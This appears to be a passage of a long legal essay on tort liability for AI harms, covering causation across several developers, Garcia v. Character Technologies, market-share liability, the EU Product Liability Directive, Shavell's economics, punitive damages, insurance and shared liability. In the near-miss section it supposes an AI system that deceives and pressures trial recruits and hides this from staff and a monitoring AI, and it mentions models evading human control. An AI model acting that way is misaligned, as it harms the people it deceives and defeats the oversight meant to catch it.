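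Proving any of this in court would be difficult. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* notes that Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models, and that skilled attackers may use other providers to avoid being watched. A's records would show the 40 requests it blocked but not the 30 that went ahead elsewhere. The plaintiff could subpoena B, but nobody keeps records for a model on an attacker's own computer. The best remedy may lie with someone other than the developers, since the National Cyber Security Centre said standard security practice could prevent nearly every attack it had seen.

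### Racing between companies

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil is one of the strongest defenders of liability for AI harms. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil contrasts these harms with climate change, where nobody can trace a particular storm to a particular ton of carbon dioxide and a tax works better than lawsuits. Weil argues that AI harms are likely to be more concentrated and easier to trace to a system and the people who built or deployed it.

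Weil nevertheless describes a chain of events that liability cannot cover. Meta releases Llama 4 openly, and Chinese labs learn enough from it to move closer to the frontier. Under that pressure, OpenAI speeds up, takes less care, and releases a system that causes harm. Weil concedes that it is "just not plausible" to hold Meta liable, because there is no proximate cause, the direct and foreseeable link that tort law requires. Other companies made free choices between Meta's release and the injury. Meta might well be liable if terrorists had instead used a modified Llama 4 to build a bioweapon. Weil suggests that some direct regulation of open releases may be justified.

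Racing is more polycentric than misuse because how cautious each company should be depends on how cautious the others are. OpenAI could argue, perhaps truthfully, that slowing down alone would only have given the lead to a less careful developer. This resembles the case against A, but with more developers and much less certain numbers. A plaintiff could still sue OpenAI as the last company in the chain, which would give OpenAI some reason to resist the pressure to race. But the judgment would not affect the release that created the pressure, and an American court may have no power over a Chinese lab. Weil thinks a treaty under which the United States and China enforced each other's tort judgments would help, but doubts that it is feasible.

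Kolt, writing about unlikely but catastrophic AI risks, goes further than Weil. Kolt argues that leading labs are under heavy pressure to outpace each other, and that the largest dangers come from technology, organisations and rules interacting, with no single system at fault. If so, some harms will have no last company to sue. *Governing Hyperobjects* extends the thought to all regulation, arguing that AI as a whole, like global warming, is too spread out for any authority to control from outside. That is far too sweeping as an argument against courts, because nobody has to sue AI as a whole, and the essay itself grants that any single AI system is easy to target.

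### Are the cases in court ordinary injuries?

Defenders of liability can reply that most of this is hypothetical, while real plaintiffs can point to an injury and a product. Dickinson writes, "Fraud is still fraud. Harm is still harm." On this view, the harder disputes are rare enough that courts can handle the ordinary ones and leave the rest to others.

The federal record supports only part of the reply. Of the 559 opinions in Yu and Hutson's review, 217 were about the use of AI in litigation, typically a party filing documents that a chatbot had written. Among the other 342, 135 concerned intellectual property, 86 consumer protection, 43 personal data, 22 discrimination and 18 competition. Only 38 concerned harmful conduct, and in one of those a company complained that another had used its AI service without paying. Also, 136 of the opinions described the technology only as AI.

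Most of these cases do not involve injuries in the everyday sense, but most are still the kind of dispute that Fuller thought courts could handle. In 57 of the intellectual property opinions, one owner of an AI system was suing another, often over a patent or a trademark, and two companies can argue that well in court.

An ordinary injury, with a clear victim and product, can also involve an interlinked risk. In litigation against Uber that Yu and Hutson describe, Uber's machine-learning model had flagged a passenger's ride as high-risk for sexual assault. Uber neither warned the passenger nor changed the driver, and the passenger was assaulted. If Uber had sent a different driver, the first driver might have picked up someone else, and matching thousands of drivers to passengers is a polycentric problem much like Fuller's football team. A jury can avoid that problem by asking only whether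 Uber should have warned the passenger. Other injuries involve more defendants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, partly because developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility.

The larger weakness in the reply is that court cases are a poor sample of harms. Yu and Hutson compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures and harms. About 26% of the incidents concerned the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, and another 8.5% concerned disinformation, surveillance and influence on a large scale. Neither group had a clear counterpart among the opinions. Discrimination made up nearly 15% of incidents but less than 5% of opinions. Judges often dismiss a case before considering the harm, because the plaintiff lacks standing or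 signed an arbitration clause, or because Section 230 protects the defendant. If courts turn away the more interlinked harms, their records will contain few of them. The comparison is crude, since the database holds only what people report and its categories don't match legal ones.

Yu and Hutson also left out state courts, which hear most American injury suits, and their search missed opinions that used words such as "algorithm" instead of "artificial intelligence". Starbuck's suit against Google is in a state court, so it would not appear in their count. A fuller count would probably include more ordinary injuries, which would support Dickinson's side, but it would still leave out harms that nobody could sue over.

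## Tracing an AI harm to a defendant

A plaintiff who gets into court still has to connect the injury to a particular defendant. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must prove duty, breach, factual cause, proximate cause and injury separately against each defendant, which becomes harder as more people contribute to the harm.

Suppose a developer licenses its model to a company that makes a coding app. The app maker switches off a safety filter because customers find it annoying. A user writes malware with the app and shuts down a hospital's computers, which the hospital had not updated for months. The attack delays a patient's operation and leaves the patient permanently disabled. The police never find the user, so the patient considers suing the developer, the app maker and the hospital.

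### Five things to prove

Duty is the easiest element to establish when someone suffers a bodily injury. Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that people generally owe a duty to take reasonable care not to cause harm, even when the harm comes through someone else's crime. Courts sometimes make exceptions for criminal misuse, and an AI developer sued over such misuse would ask for one.

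To prove breach, the patient has to show what each company should have done differently, and the right precaution for one company depends on what the others do. For example, whether a developer is careless to let app makers switch off a filter may depend on how many of them do. The developer can say it relied on the app maker, and the app maker can say it relied on the model to refuse dangerous requests. A jury could find both careless, but it would need experts to explain why. According to Ramakrishnan, many people with that expertise used to work for the leading developers or need their cooperation to study the models.

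Factual cause is harder still to prove. The patient has to show that the company's carelessness made the difference, not just that the attacker used its model. In the earlier example of two developers, 30 of the 40 misuses that developer A could have blocked would have gone ahead on another model, so A's carelessness made a difference to only one in four of its victims. All 40 would lose, because a plaintiff has to show that causation is more likely than not. B's 20 victims would lose for the same reason, since 15 of those misuses would also have moved to another model. Yet if both developers had been careful, 45 of the 60 misuses would never have happened. Each victim could show that the two companies' carelessness together probably caused the injury, but not that either company's carelessness probably did so on its own.

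A judge might find a way round this. A gunman who kills someone has caused the death even if a second gunman was waiting round the corner. By the same reasoning, a developer whose model helped with an attack should not escape liability because another model would have helped too. But this argument works better for harmful acts than for missing precautions, because the complaint in those cases is that the precaution would have prevented the injury.

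A stranger's deliberate crime can break the chain of proximate cause between a company's carelessness and an injury, but a foreseeable crime often does not. The app maker's argument on this point would be weak, because the filter was meant to stop malware. California lawmakers have also barred defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, describes that statute as part of a trend towards deciding causation on the facts of each case.

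Finally, the injury has to be of a kind that negligence law protects against. The patient's disability qualifies, but a supplier that lost a week's orders while the hospital was offline would probably recover nothing, because there is generally no duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss. This rule may also apply to a suit described by K&L Gates, in which the insurer Nippon Life is suing OpenAI for the cost of dealing with meritless court filings that someone prepared with AI.

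### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, tested several of these steps against a chain of companies. In October 2024 she sued Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. According to her complaint, the founders built a chatbot model at Google, which refused to release it on safety grounds. They left in 2021 to start Character.AI. Google later supplied the company with computing power, and in August 2024 it made a $2.7 billion deal to license the technology and rehire the founders.

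In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, the defendants asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway took the complaint's allegations as true and let most of the claims proceed.

Character.AI argued that product liability did not apply because it provided a service. Courts don't generally treat words or ideas as products, so Conway divided the complaint. She treated the app as a product where Garcia objected to its design, including the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, such as stuttering, but not where Garcia objected to the ideas or expressions in it. A jury might have found this distinction hard to follow, because Garcia's son came to harm through conversations. Conway reasoned that the design defects had made those conversations possible.

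Under Florida law, people normally have no duty to prevent another person's suicide unless they have taken custody of that person, as a hospital does. Garcia argued that Character.AI's control over its chatbot was enough to create this duty. Conway found no authority for that and relied instead on a broader rule that anyone who creates a general and foreseeable risk has a duty to reduce it if they are in a position to control it. According to the complaint, the defendants knew the app was dangerous when they released it.

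The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case. Conway agreed that Character.AI could defend its users' right to receive speech. But the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech, and she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that they are. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary from a free-speech group that opposed the ruling, calls her analysis cursory and notes that defendants have no automatic right to appeal such a decision immediately.

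The ruling on Google matters most for interlinked risks, because Google neither made nor distributed the app. Conway held that Google would not be liable merely because Character.AI used technology that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing services. If those allegations are true, Google might be liable as the maker of a defective component.

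Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI, which requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help with it. Google's research into the dangers of its models supported an inference that it knew of the wrong. The Supreme Court had rejected a similar claim against Twitter over terrorists' use of its platform, partly because Twitter gave them the same service as everybody else, whereas Google had tailored its services to Character.AI's needs. By this reasoning, a developer that sells standard access to its model is much safer from an aiding and abetting claim, though it may still count as a component maker.

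Only Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress on herself failed outright, partly because the conduct was directed at her son and she was not present.

On 7 January 2026, a court filing showed that the parties had agreed to settle. Duffy reported for CNN that the defendants had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the filings contained no admission of liability and that the companies did not disclose the terms.

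So no jury decided whether the app was defective, whether its design caused the death, or what Google had supplied, and no one had to divide responsibility among Google, Character.AI and the founders. Other judges can follow Conway's reasoning or ignore it. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog, the law professor Eric Goldman predicted that the ruling would encourage more suits but warned that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. The law firm K&L Gates finds that plaintiffs now tend to challenge a system's safeguards, default settings and marketing instead of particular replies, which helps them avoid arguments about free speech.

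### Rules for harms with several causes

Courts had rules for shared causes long before AI. In some states, they ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, meaning more than a trivial one. This test helps when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, since neither fire was necessary. It also suits the hospital attack, because a jury need not pick one cause from the model, the missing filter and the outdated computers. But the test is vague, and in California a factor generally doesn't count as substantial if the same harm would have happened without it. So the developer could still argue that the attacker would have used another model.

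Under joint and several liability, a plaintiff can collect the whole award from any one of the defendants responsible for the same harm, and that defendant has to recover the others' shares. Suppose a jury awards the patient $10 million and assigns 50% of the fault to the user, 30% to the app maker and 20% to the developer. If the user cannot be found and the app maker is bankrupt, the developer pays $10 million. Many states have restricted this rule. In Florida, the developer would normally pay only its $2 million, and for the same reason Tesla's $42.6 million in compensatory damages covered only its 33% share of about $129 million in losses. Joint and several liability protects victims well when small, poor firms build apps on a large developer's model, but it can make the developer pay mostly for other people's fault.

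Both rules assume that the plaintiff knows who contributed to the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired towards the plaintiff, and nobody could tell whose shot hit his eye. California's highest court held each hunter liable for the full harm unless he could prove he had not caused it.

The same court, the Supreme Court of California, faced a harder version of this problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell developed a tumour that she blamed on DES, a synthetic hormone her mother had taken to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES using the same formula, and after so many years she could not identify which one had made the drug her mother took. Only five were involved in the appeal, so the *Summers* rule might have made five innocent companies pay.

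By four votes to three, the Supreme Court of California let a woman sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug DES that her mother might have taken. Each maker would pay its market share of the damages unless it proved that it could not have made the dose her mother took. The court held in 1985 that a single company with 10% of the market did not have a substantial share, and confirmed in 1988 that each company owes only its own share.

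Suppose a plaintiff wins $1 million from three makers with 50%, 25% and 15% of the market. They pay $500,000, $250,000 and $150,000, and she doesn't recover the remaining $100,000. The maker with 25% probably had nothing to do with her injury, which was the dissenting judges' main complaint. But over 100 similar plaintiffs, it pays $25 million, about what it would owe if courts could identify the 25 women its drug had injured.

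This arithmetic works because every company's DES was equally dangerous. AI models are not. Imagine three developers whose models give dangerous help at different rates, and a $1 million injury that nobody can trace to one of them:

| Developer | Share of use | Dangerous answers per million sessions | Share of dangerous answers | Payment by market share | Payment by share of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
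| A | 60% | 1 | 20% | $600,000 | $200,000 |
| B | 30% | 2 | 20% | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| C | 10% | 18 | 60% | $100,000 | $600,000 |

Market-share liability charges the safest developer the most relative to the harm it causes. A court could weight the shares by danger, but it would need reliable failure rates for every model, including open ones that people run privately. The rule might work for a narrower group, such as dozens of websites that use the same unmodified open model to make fake nude images, because their products are as interchangeable to a victim as different manufacturers' versions of the drug DES.

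The *Summers* rule may fit AI better if only a few careless developers could have been responsible and all of them are in court. Developers that run models on their own servers can keep logs, which may let them clear themselves, as the hunters in that case could not. Logging doesn't help when the attacker may have used an open model whose developer has no logs.

Sindell also argued that the drug companies acted together by copying one another's testing and marketing. The court refused to treat ordinary imitation as a common plan, so AI developers that match each other's hurried releases would probably not count as acting together. The court also declined to hold a whole industry liable for following a shared safety standard. A federal court had been willing to consider such liability for six makers of blasting caps, which had handed some safety work to their trade association. The California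 court found DES different because it had some 200 makers, no similar arrangement and close federal regulation. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers and far lighter regulation, so a plaintiff might have a better argument than Sindell did, but would still have to show that one of the defendants' models had been involved.

### Adapting negligence

Ramakrishnan would make negligence the main basis for AI liability. Product liability applies only when someone sells or distributes a product, so it would not cover harm from a model stolen from a badly protected server or from a company's internal use of a model. Negligence covers both cases and also lets a jury consider a model's benefits to people other than its buyers, which strict liability largely leaves out.

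Ramakrishnan admits that negligence law has gaps, and illustrates one with a famous stock trader who also trains parrots. A parrot escapes and says plausible things about the market, and a stranger who acts on them loses money. The stranger can't sue, because the trader had no duty to prevent purely financial loss. Under current rules, a developer whose AI sales agent defrauds a customer is in much the same position. A child who suffers severe distress from a chatbot's sexual messages, but no physical injury, may also have no negligence claim.

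Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts, such as fraud, if a person did them. A general duty to avoid causing distress would go too far, because a developer that retired a popular model might then have to pay users who grieved. The narrower duty has some precedent. New York's highest court allowed a fraud victim to sue an investment bank for failing to supervise the employee responsible, even though the loss was purely financial.

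The other main proposal is a malfunction doctrine. If a plaintiff shows that a model clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user's suicide, the case would go to a jury without further proof of carelessness. The jury could still side with the developer. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care. Ramakrishnan expects most such plaintiffs could eventually find evidence of carelessness, but the cost of finding it lowers settlements and deters some people from suing.

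This would have helped Garcia more than the hospital patient, because a model that writes malware for a user who disguises the request hasn't obviously malfunctioned. And if the app maker removed a filter, a malfunction doesn't show which company was careless.

Under the doctrine, the plaintiff must also prove causation, but Ramakrishnan points out that judges often relax that requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In a 1998 case, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and an accident of that kind happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. This would help the patient against the app maker, but much less if the app maker had good evidence that the attacker would have used another model.

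### Liability without fault

Gabriel Weil favours strict liability because some dangerous behaviour may be impossible to predict or prevent with current science. Weil argues that a negligence claim then fails, because the developer skipped no reasonable precaution, and the victim bears the loss. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model at all can be careless, just as selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone can be. Ramakrishnan also found no AI case in which the developer had argued that its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The argument about release is good for models with large known risks, but less convincing when a developer tested thoroughly, released the model sensibly and was unlucky. Somebody still has to bear the loss in that case, and the *Sindell* majority thought manufacturers better able to do so than the people they injure.

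John McGinnis, a Northwestern law professor quoted by JURIST, objects that courts cannot know enough to weigh all the consequences of strict liability, which might keep very beneficial systems off the market. Fuller had a similar worry about people who are not in the courtroom.

Strict product liability helps victims of interlinked harms because they do not have to work out which company was careless, and the companies that sold the product can argue among themselves about who should pay. Ramakrishnan accepts that some strict product liability for egregious behaviour may be justified alongside negligence. Even under strict liability, however, the victim must still prove causation.

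### The European Union's presumptions

European lawmakers have made causation easier to prove. The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. According to K&L Gates, it covers software, including AI, and extends liability to companies that substantially modify an AI system.

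Claimants do not have to prove fault, but they must prove a defect, damage and a causal link. Article 10 helps them with presumptions that the company can rebut. A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in reasonably foreseeable use. It must presume causation if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. The malfunction rule resembles the stronger version of Ramakrishnan's proposal, because the company has to rebut the presumption.

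Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the damage, such as a hacker's, also does not reduce what a company owes the victim. When several companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can usually claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

This partly addresses a problem that Tran (2026) describes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*. If a Southeast Asian firm builds a medical chatbot on an open American model, local courts can hold the firm responsible more easily than the American developer, whose liability is unsettled. But the EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Companies can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state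 removes that defence. Harm from the unpredictable failures Weil describes might therefore go uncompensated.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data files, but not discrimination, defamation or purely financial loss. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people bring fault-based claims. If a claimant proved that a company had breached its duty of care, a court could have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A job applicant who loses out to a biased hiring tool still has to rely on other EU and national rules, such as discrimination law.

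## What the threat of damages makes AI developers do

The prospect of damages also affects companies that nobody has sued yet. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explains why in *Liability for Accidents* (2008). If a company spends x on care and is left with a probability p of an accident that does harm h, the expected cost to society is x + ph. A company that always pays for the harm it causes bears the same expected cost, so it has a reason to choose the level of care that minimizes it, without a judge having to say what that level is.

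The threat of damages avoids much of Fuller's difficulty, because the jury settles one sum of money and the company works out the redesign. The threat also reaches every developer at once. In the example of developers A and B, separate cases missed the better outcome in which both tightened their refusals. If each developer instead had to pay for every misuse of its own model, A would avoid 40 payments by tightening, though it would also stop 15 defensive tasks. B would have a similar reason to tighten, especially once attackers who left A began to arrive. Both would probably tighten, and no judge would need to know where the attackers went.

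But the law doesn't make developers liable for every misuse. Under the ordinary causation rule, A owes its 40 victims nothing. A company can also reduce the damages it owes by excluding the people most likely to be hurt. When Character.AI barred under-18s, it reduced its exposure to lawsuits over harm to them, whether or not they were safer on the sites they moved to.

### Shavell's comparison with regulation

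*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) compares liability and regulation on four grounds: whether private parties or officials know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. On these grounds, Shavell thought existing practice broadly made sense, with liability mainly controlling the typical tort and regulation directly constraining activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. Using a formal model, Shavell had found in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) that neither system reduces risk by the right amount on its own and that using both is generally better.

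People who write about frontier AI disagree most about who knows enough to judge its risks. If companies understand their risks better than officials do, that favours liability, which lets companies choose their own precautions. Weil thinks AI companies do understand their risks better. An agency would have to estimate the danger from each model and the cost of each rule, and would probably make some rules too strict and others too lax. Van der Merwe and colleagues also expect regulators to know much less than developers, but they doubt that juries have the expertise to judge developers.

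Ramakrishnan starts from the same gap but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Weil. Nobody yet understands some of the worst possible risks well, such as a model that evades human control, and society depends on developers to investigate them. Which system makes developers do that research therefore matters more than who knows more today. Weil thinks strict liability does, because a developer that must pay for every accident gains from inventing new precautions, while a regulator can only require known ones. Ramakrishnan thinks the fear of lawsuits can discourage the research.

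Misuse can move from one developer's models to a rival's, where the first developer can't see it. An agency that could collect records from every developer might understand these shifts better than any single developer, though it too would miss most misuse of open models.

Shavell's usual remedy for companies escaping suit is to raise the damages. If victims successfully sue over only one harm in four, quadrupling each award gives the company the right incentive on average. AI developers could escape often because, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI. And no multiplier helps A's 40 victims, because they have no award to multiply.

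A developer can also improve its chances of avoiding liability by publishing a model for anyone to download, since it then has no logs that could link the model to an attack. Ramakrishnan notes that the causation requirement therefore rewards the riskier form of release. Under negligence, the developer still has to worry that a jury will call the release careless, but under strict liability it does not.

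Liability can be cheaper to run than regulation because the legal system spends money only after somebody is hurt, while an agency has to inspect companies that may never hurt anyone. But Shavell reports estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. People also sue to recover their own losses, not to deter the next accident. Suppose a $10 precaution would prevent a certain loss of $1,000, and a lawsuit costs $20,000. Nobody would sue, so the threat of damages would give the company no reason to take the precaution. Many small harms from AI could go undeterred in the same way unless victims can join their claims.

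### When the harm is larger than the company

A company that cannot pay the full damages is judgment-proof, and the threat of a lawsuit affects it less. If a company worth W has a probability p of causing a harm H larger than W, it expects to lose pW, not pH. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer worth $5 billion might cause a disaster costing $200 billion, and it can choose among three safety regimes. The table adds the option of doing nothing, assumes strict liability, and gives amounts in millions of dollars.

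| Safety regime | Cost of regime | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Developer expects to pay | Developer's total cost | Society's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,000 | 50 | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 25 | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 200 | 5 | 205 | 400 |

The comprehensive regime is by far the best for society, but the developer chooses the basic one because the advanced regime would cost it $40 million more and save it only $25 million in expected payments.

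Ramakrishnan is partly right that negligence works better here, since a careful developer can escape liability altogether. If a court would treat the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer's total cost under that regime falls to $50 million, and the developer chooses it over the basic regime. But the comprehensive regime costs twice what the developer would expect to lose by taking no care at all. If the court required the comprehensive regime, a developer that only minimised its expected costs would go back to the basic regime and accept the risk of a verdict, so the stricter standard would produce less safety.

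The problem shrinks quickly as the developer grows. On the same figures, a developer worth more than $37.5 billion would choose the comprehensive regime even under strict liability, though it could pay for less than a fifth of the damage from the disaster. The largest technology companies may therefore have good reason to take many expensive precautions, but they have much less reason to limit the size of a disaster that would bankrupt them anyway. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model with a 1% risk of doing $1 trillion of damage, or release it more profitably with a 1% risk of doing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would take everything the developer has, so it chooses the more profitable release.

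Very small companies have the same problem with ordinary injuries. A companion site that earns $100 a month could not pay the damages for a single death. If lawsuits push teenagers from a large chatbot company to sites like that, the teenagers will be using products from companies that the threat of damages hardly deters.

Liability can also make a company in trouble more reckless. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has caused enormous harm and is awaiting trial. It may gamble on a riskier product because only a huge success would save it, and in AI this could mean racing even faster. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that, among healthy companies, damages deter only those that recognise the danger, so the developers that underestimate their risks most may release the most.

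### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes collecting the damages before the disaster, in cases where a smaller accident has exposed the danger. In Weil's example, an AI system is running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining, and hides this from the staff and from a second AI system that is supposed to monitor it. The drug harms 100 participants, who each lose $100,000 and sue.

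Ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. Suppose the jury also finds that deploying a system like this carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk was 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. Weil would have the developer pay this too, as punitive damages of $20 million to each participant. A court might well collect $2 billion from a large developer before a catastrophe, whereas nobody could collect $1 trillion after one.

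The sum is right only if every such deployment leads to a successful lawsuit. If one in ten does, Shavell's multiplier raises the punitive damages to $20 billion, which could bankrupt some developers. The sum also depends heavily on the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure well. If the true chance was 0.02%, the developer should have paid $200 million.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that court errors make lawsuits unpredictable, and that this risk discourages innovation and other useful activity by companies. They suggest that officials could gather some information about companies' risks in advance and set safety standards. Companies that met the standards would face smaller penalties or no tort liability at all, depending on the situation.

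Weil replies that regulators have to estimate the same risks, at least implicitly, and earlier than a jury, which would already have seen how the system failed. This is a fair point about any single model, but an agency could compare failures at many companies, while a jury mostly hears about one.

American law also restricts punitive damages in several ways. They normally require malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks few plaintiffs injured by AI could prove. Courts are wary of punitive awards many times larger than the compensation, and the award in Weil's example is 200 times larger. The Tesla jury's punitive award was less than five times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case, as nearly all the victims of Weil's imagined catastrophe would be. The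 jury may still consider the danger to such people in judging how badly the company behaved.

Weil thinks state courts have the power to drop the recklessness requirement, and legislatures could do it by statute. Neither could remove the constitutional limits. Weil, one of the strongest defenders of liability for AI, prefers legislation to case-by-case lawmaking by judges, because developers respond to the liability they expect and judges may take too long to establish a rule.

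Weil also accepts that the idea itself has limits. If developers expect no smaller accidents before a catastrophe, they will not expect to pay for near misses. A developer might also find a cheap way to prevent the small accidents that leaves the larger danger in place, for example by stopping its system from lying to trial recruits without making it more trustworthy elsewhere. Weil sees no strong reason to expect either problem, but the second seems plausible because companies tend to fix the failures that cost them money. Competition between countries is another limit, since a $2 billion award against an American developer doesn't bind a rival abroad. Even a developer that faces full liability may be unable to keep out hackers working for a foreign government. Weil suggests that this may call for direct regulation and government help with security.

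### Insurance and shared liability

Legislators could also make developers buy liability insurance. Under Weil's proposal, the required cover would grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy the model unless it found an affordable policy or raised enough money to insure itself. Developers would pay for the risk as soon as they deployed, long before any trial, and a cautious insurer could influence the decision to deploy even if the developer was overconfident.

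If an insurer covered the whole $200 billion disaster and charged premiums equal to the expected harm, it would charge about $2 billion for the basic safety regime and $200 million for the comprehensive one. The developer would then choose the comprehensive regime. Cover capped at $20 billion would move the developer only as far as the advanced regime. Insurance has another advantage for interlinked risks, because an insurer with both A and B as customers would pay for a misuse whichever model the attacker chose. It would therefore have a reason to press both to tighten their safeguards.

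All of this depends on the insurer being able to see what the developer does. Shavell explains that insurers who can't observe their customers' care typically sell only partial cover, and so the customers take too little care. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that insurers usually cap their cover and may be unable to price disasters that have never happened. Some scholars think that insurers do less to monitor and improve their customers' behaviour than people often suppose.

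Nuclear power offers a precedent for compulsory insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators buy insurance but capped their liability, so the public bears the cost of a disaster beyond the cap. Weil opposes a similar cap for AI. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so Weil wants developers to keep bearing the cost of the worst outcomes.

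In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes spreading that cost across the industry by making the other frontier developers cover whatever a company could not pay after a catastrophe. If the developer worth $5 billion caused the $200 billion disaster, its rivals would owe the other $195 billion, and a rival with a 20% share would pay $39 billion. Friedman would base each developer's share on how risky it is, using a formula that might include computing power and AI revenue, much as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation charges riskier banks more for deposit insurance.

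Shared liability would give developers a reason to watch one another and share safety techniques. They might also insure one another, as many of the largest American law firms do. This would weaken the incentive to race, because a rival's carelessness would become a cost to everyone. Of these proposals, shared liability fits interlinked risks best, since it makes each company care about danger at the others.

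The formula is a weak point because computing power and revenue measure a company's size better than its carelessness. A large, careful developer might pay more than a small, reckless one, and better testing would not reduce its share. Developers would also need access to one another's secrets to monitor the risk properly, and the scheme would have trouble covering foreign companies or the many small firms that adapt open models. The whole industry might be unable to pay for the largest disasters. Friedman cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

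### What developers choose not to find out

A developer that tests its model for a new danger may create the evidence that later defeats it in court. Ramakrishnan explains that the results can help a plaintiff prove causation and show that the company knew of the risk, which can lead to punitive damages. Makers of toxic substances and other dangerous products already face this problem, but regulators often push them to test anyway. American AI developers face far less of that pressure.

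Testing can also help a company defend itself. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, is suing OpenAI over its GPT-4o model. The complaint alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a day before Google's Gemini. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and that the model had passed, a defense that a developer that had done no tests could not have offered.

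The effect of liability probably depends on how well known the risk is. Everyone knows that some chatbot users are suicidal, so a developer that fails to test for this looks careless. If nobody outside the company has thought of a danger, no plaintiff's lawyer can point to the missing test, and a developer that looks for the danger takes on a legal risk that rivals avoid by not looking. Ramakrishnan's worry is therefore strongest for the new and poorly understood risks that matter most at the frontier.

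Discovery works in the other direction by forcing companies to disclose what they already know. Meta, for example, offered parents and teenagers optional safety tools on its social media apps. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* reports that, according to internal data made public through litigation, adoption of some of these tools was below 2%. Parental supervision covered less than 1% of young users in the United States. The institute campaigns for safer default settings, so the figures help its case, but they came from Meta's own records. They make it much harder to argue that offering an optional tool is enough.

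Such disclosures can have effects well beyond the plaintiff's case. Ramakrishnan cites research showing that private lawsuits have helped start car recalls, and other studies in which reputational damage deterred companies more than the money they had to pay. Regulators and rivals' customers can also use what a lawsuit reveals. A single case can therefore help with an interlinked risk even if the judgment does little.

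But plaintiffs could get the Meta figures only because Meta had counted its users. Discovery cannot produce a study that nobody carried out, and staff who expect lawyers to read their files may write less down. Discovery therefore does more to expose known dangers than to uncover new ones.

Legislators could change these incentives. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring developers to investigate and document their risks, and treating this work as evidence of reasonable care. They also suggest strict liability for some risks, so that plaintiffs would not need to prove what the company knew. Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would help much, because plaintiffs would still use evidence of what the company knew to seek punitive damages, and proof that a model caused harm would become even more costly to the developer.

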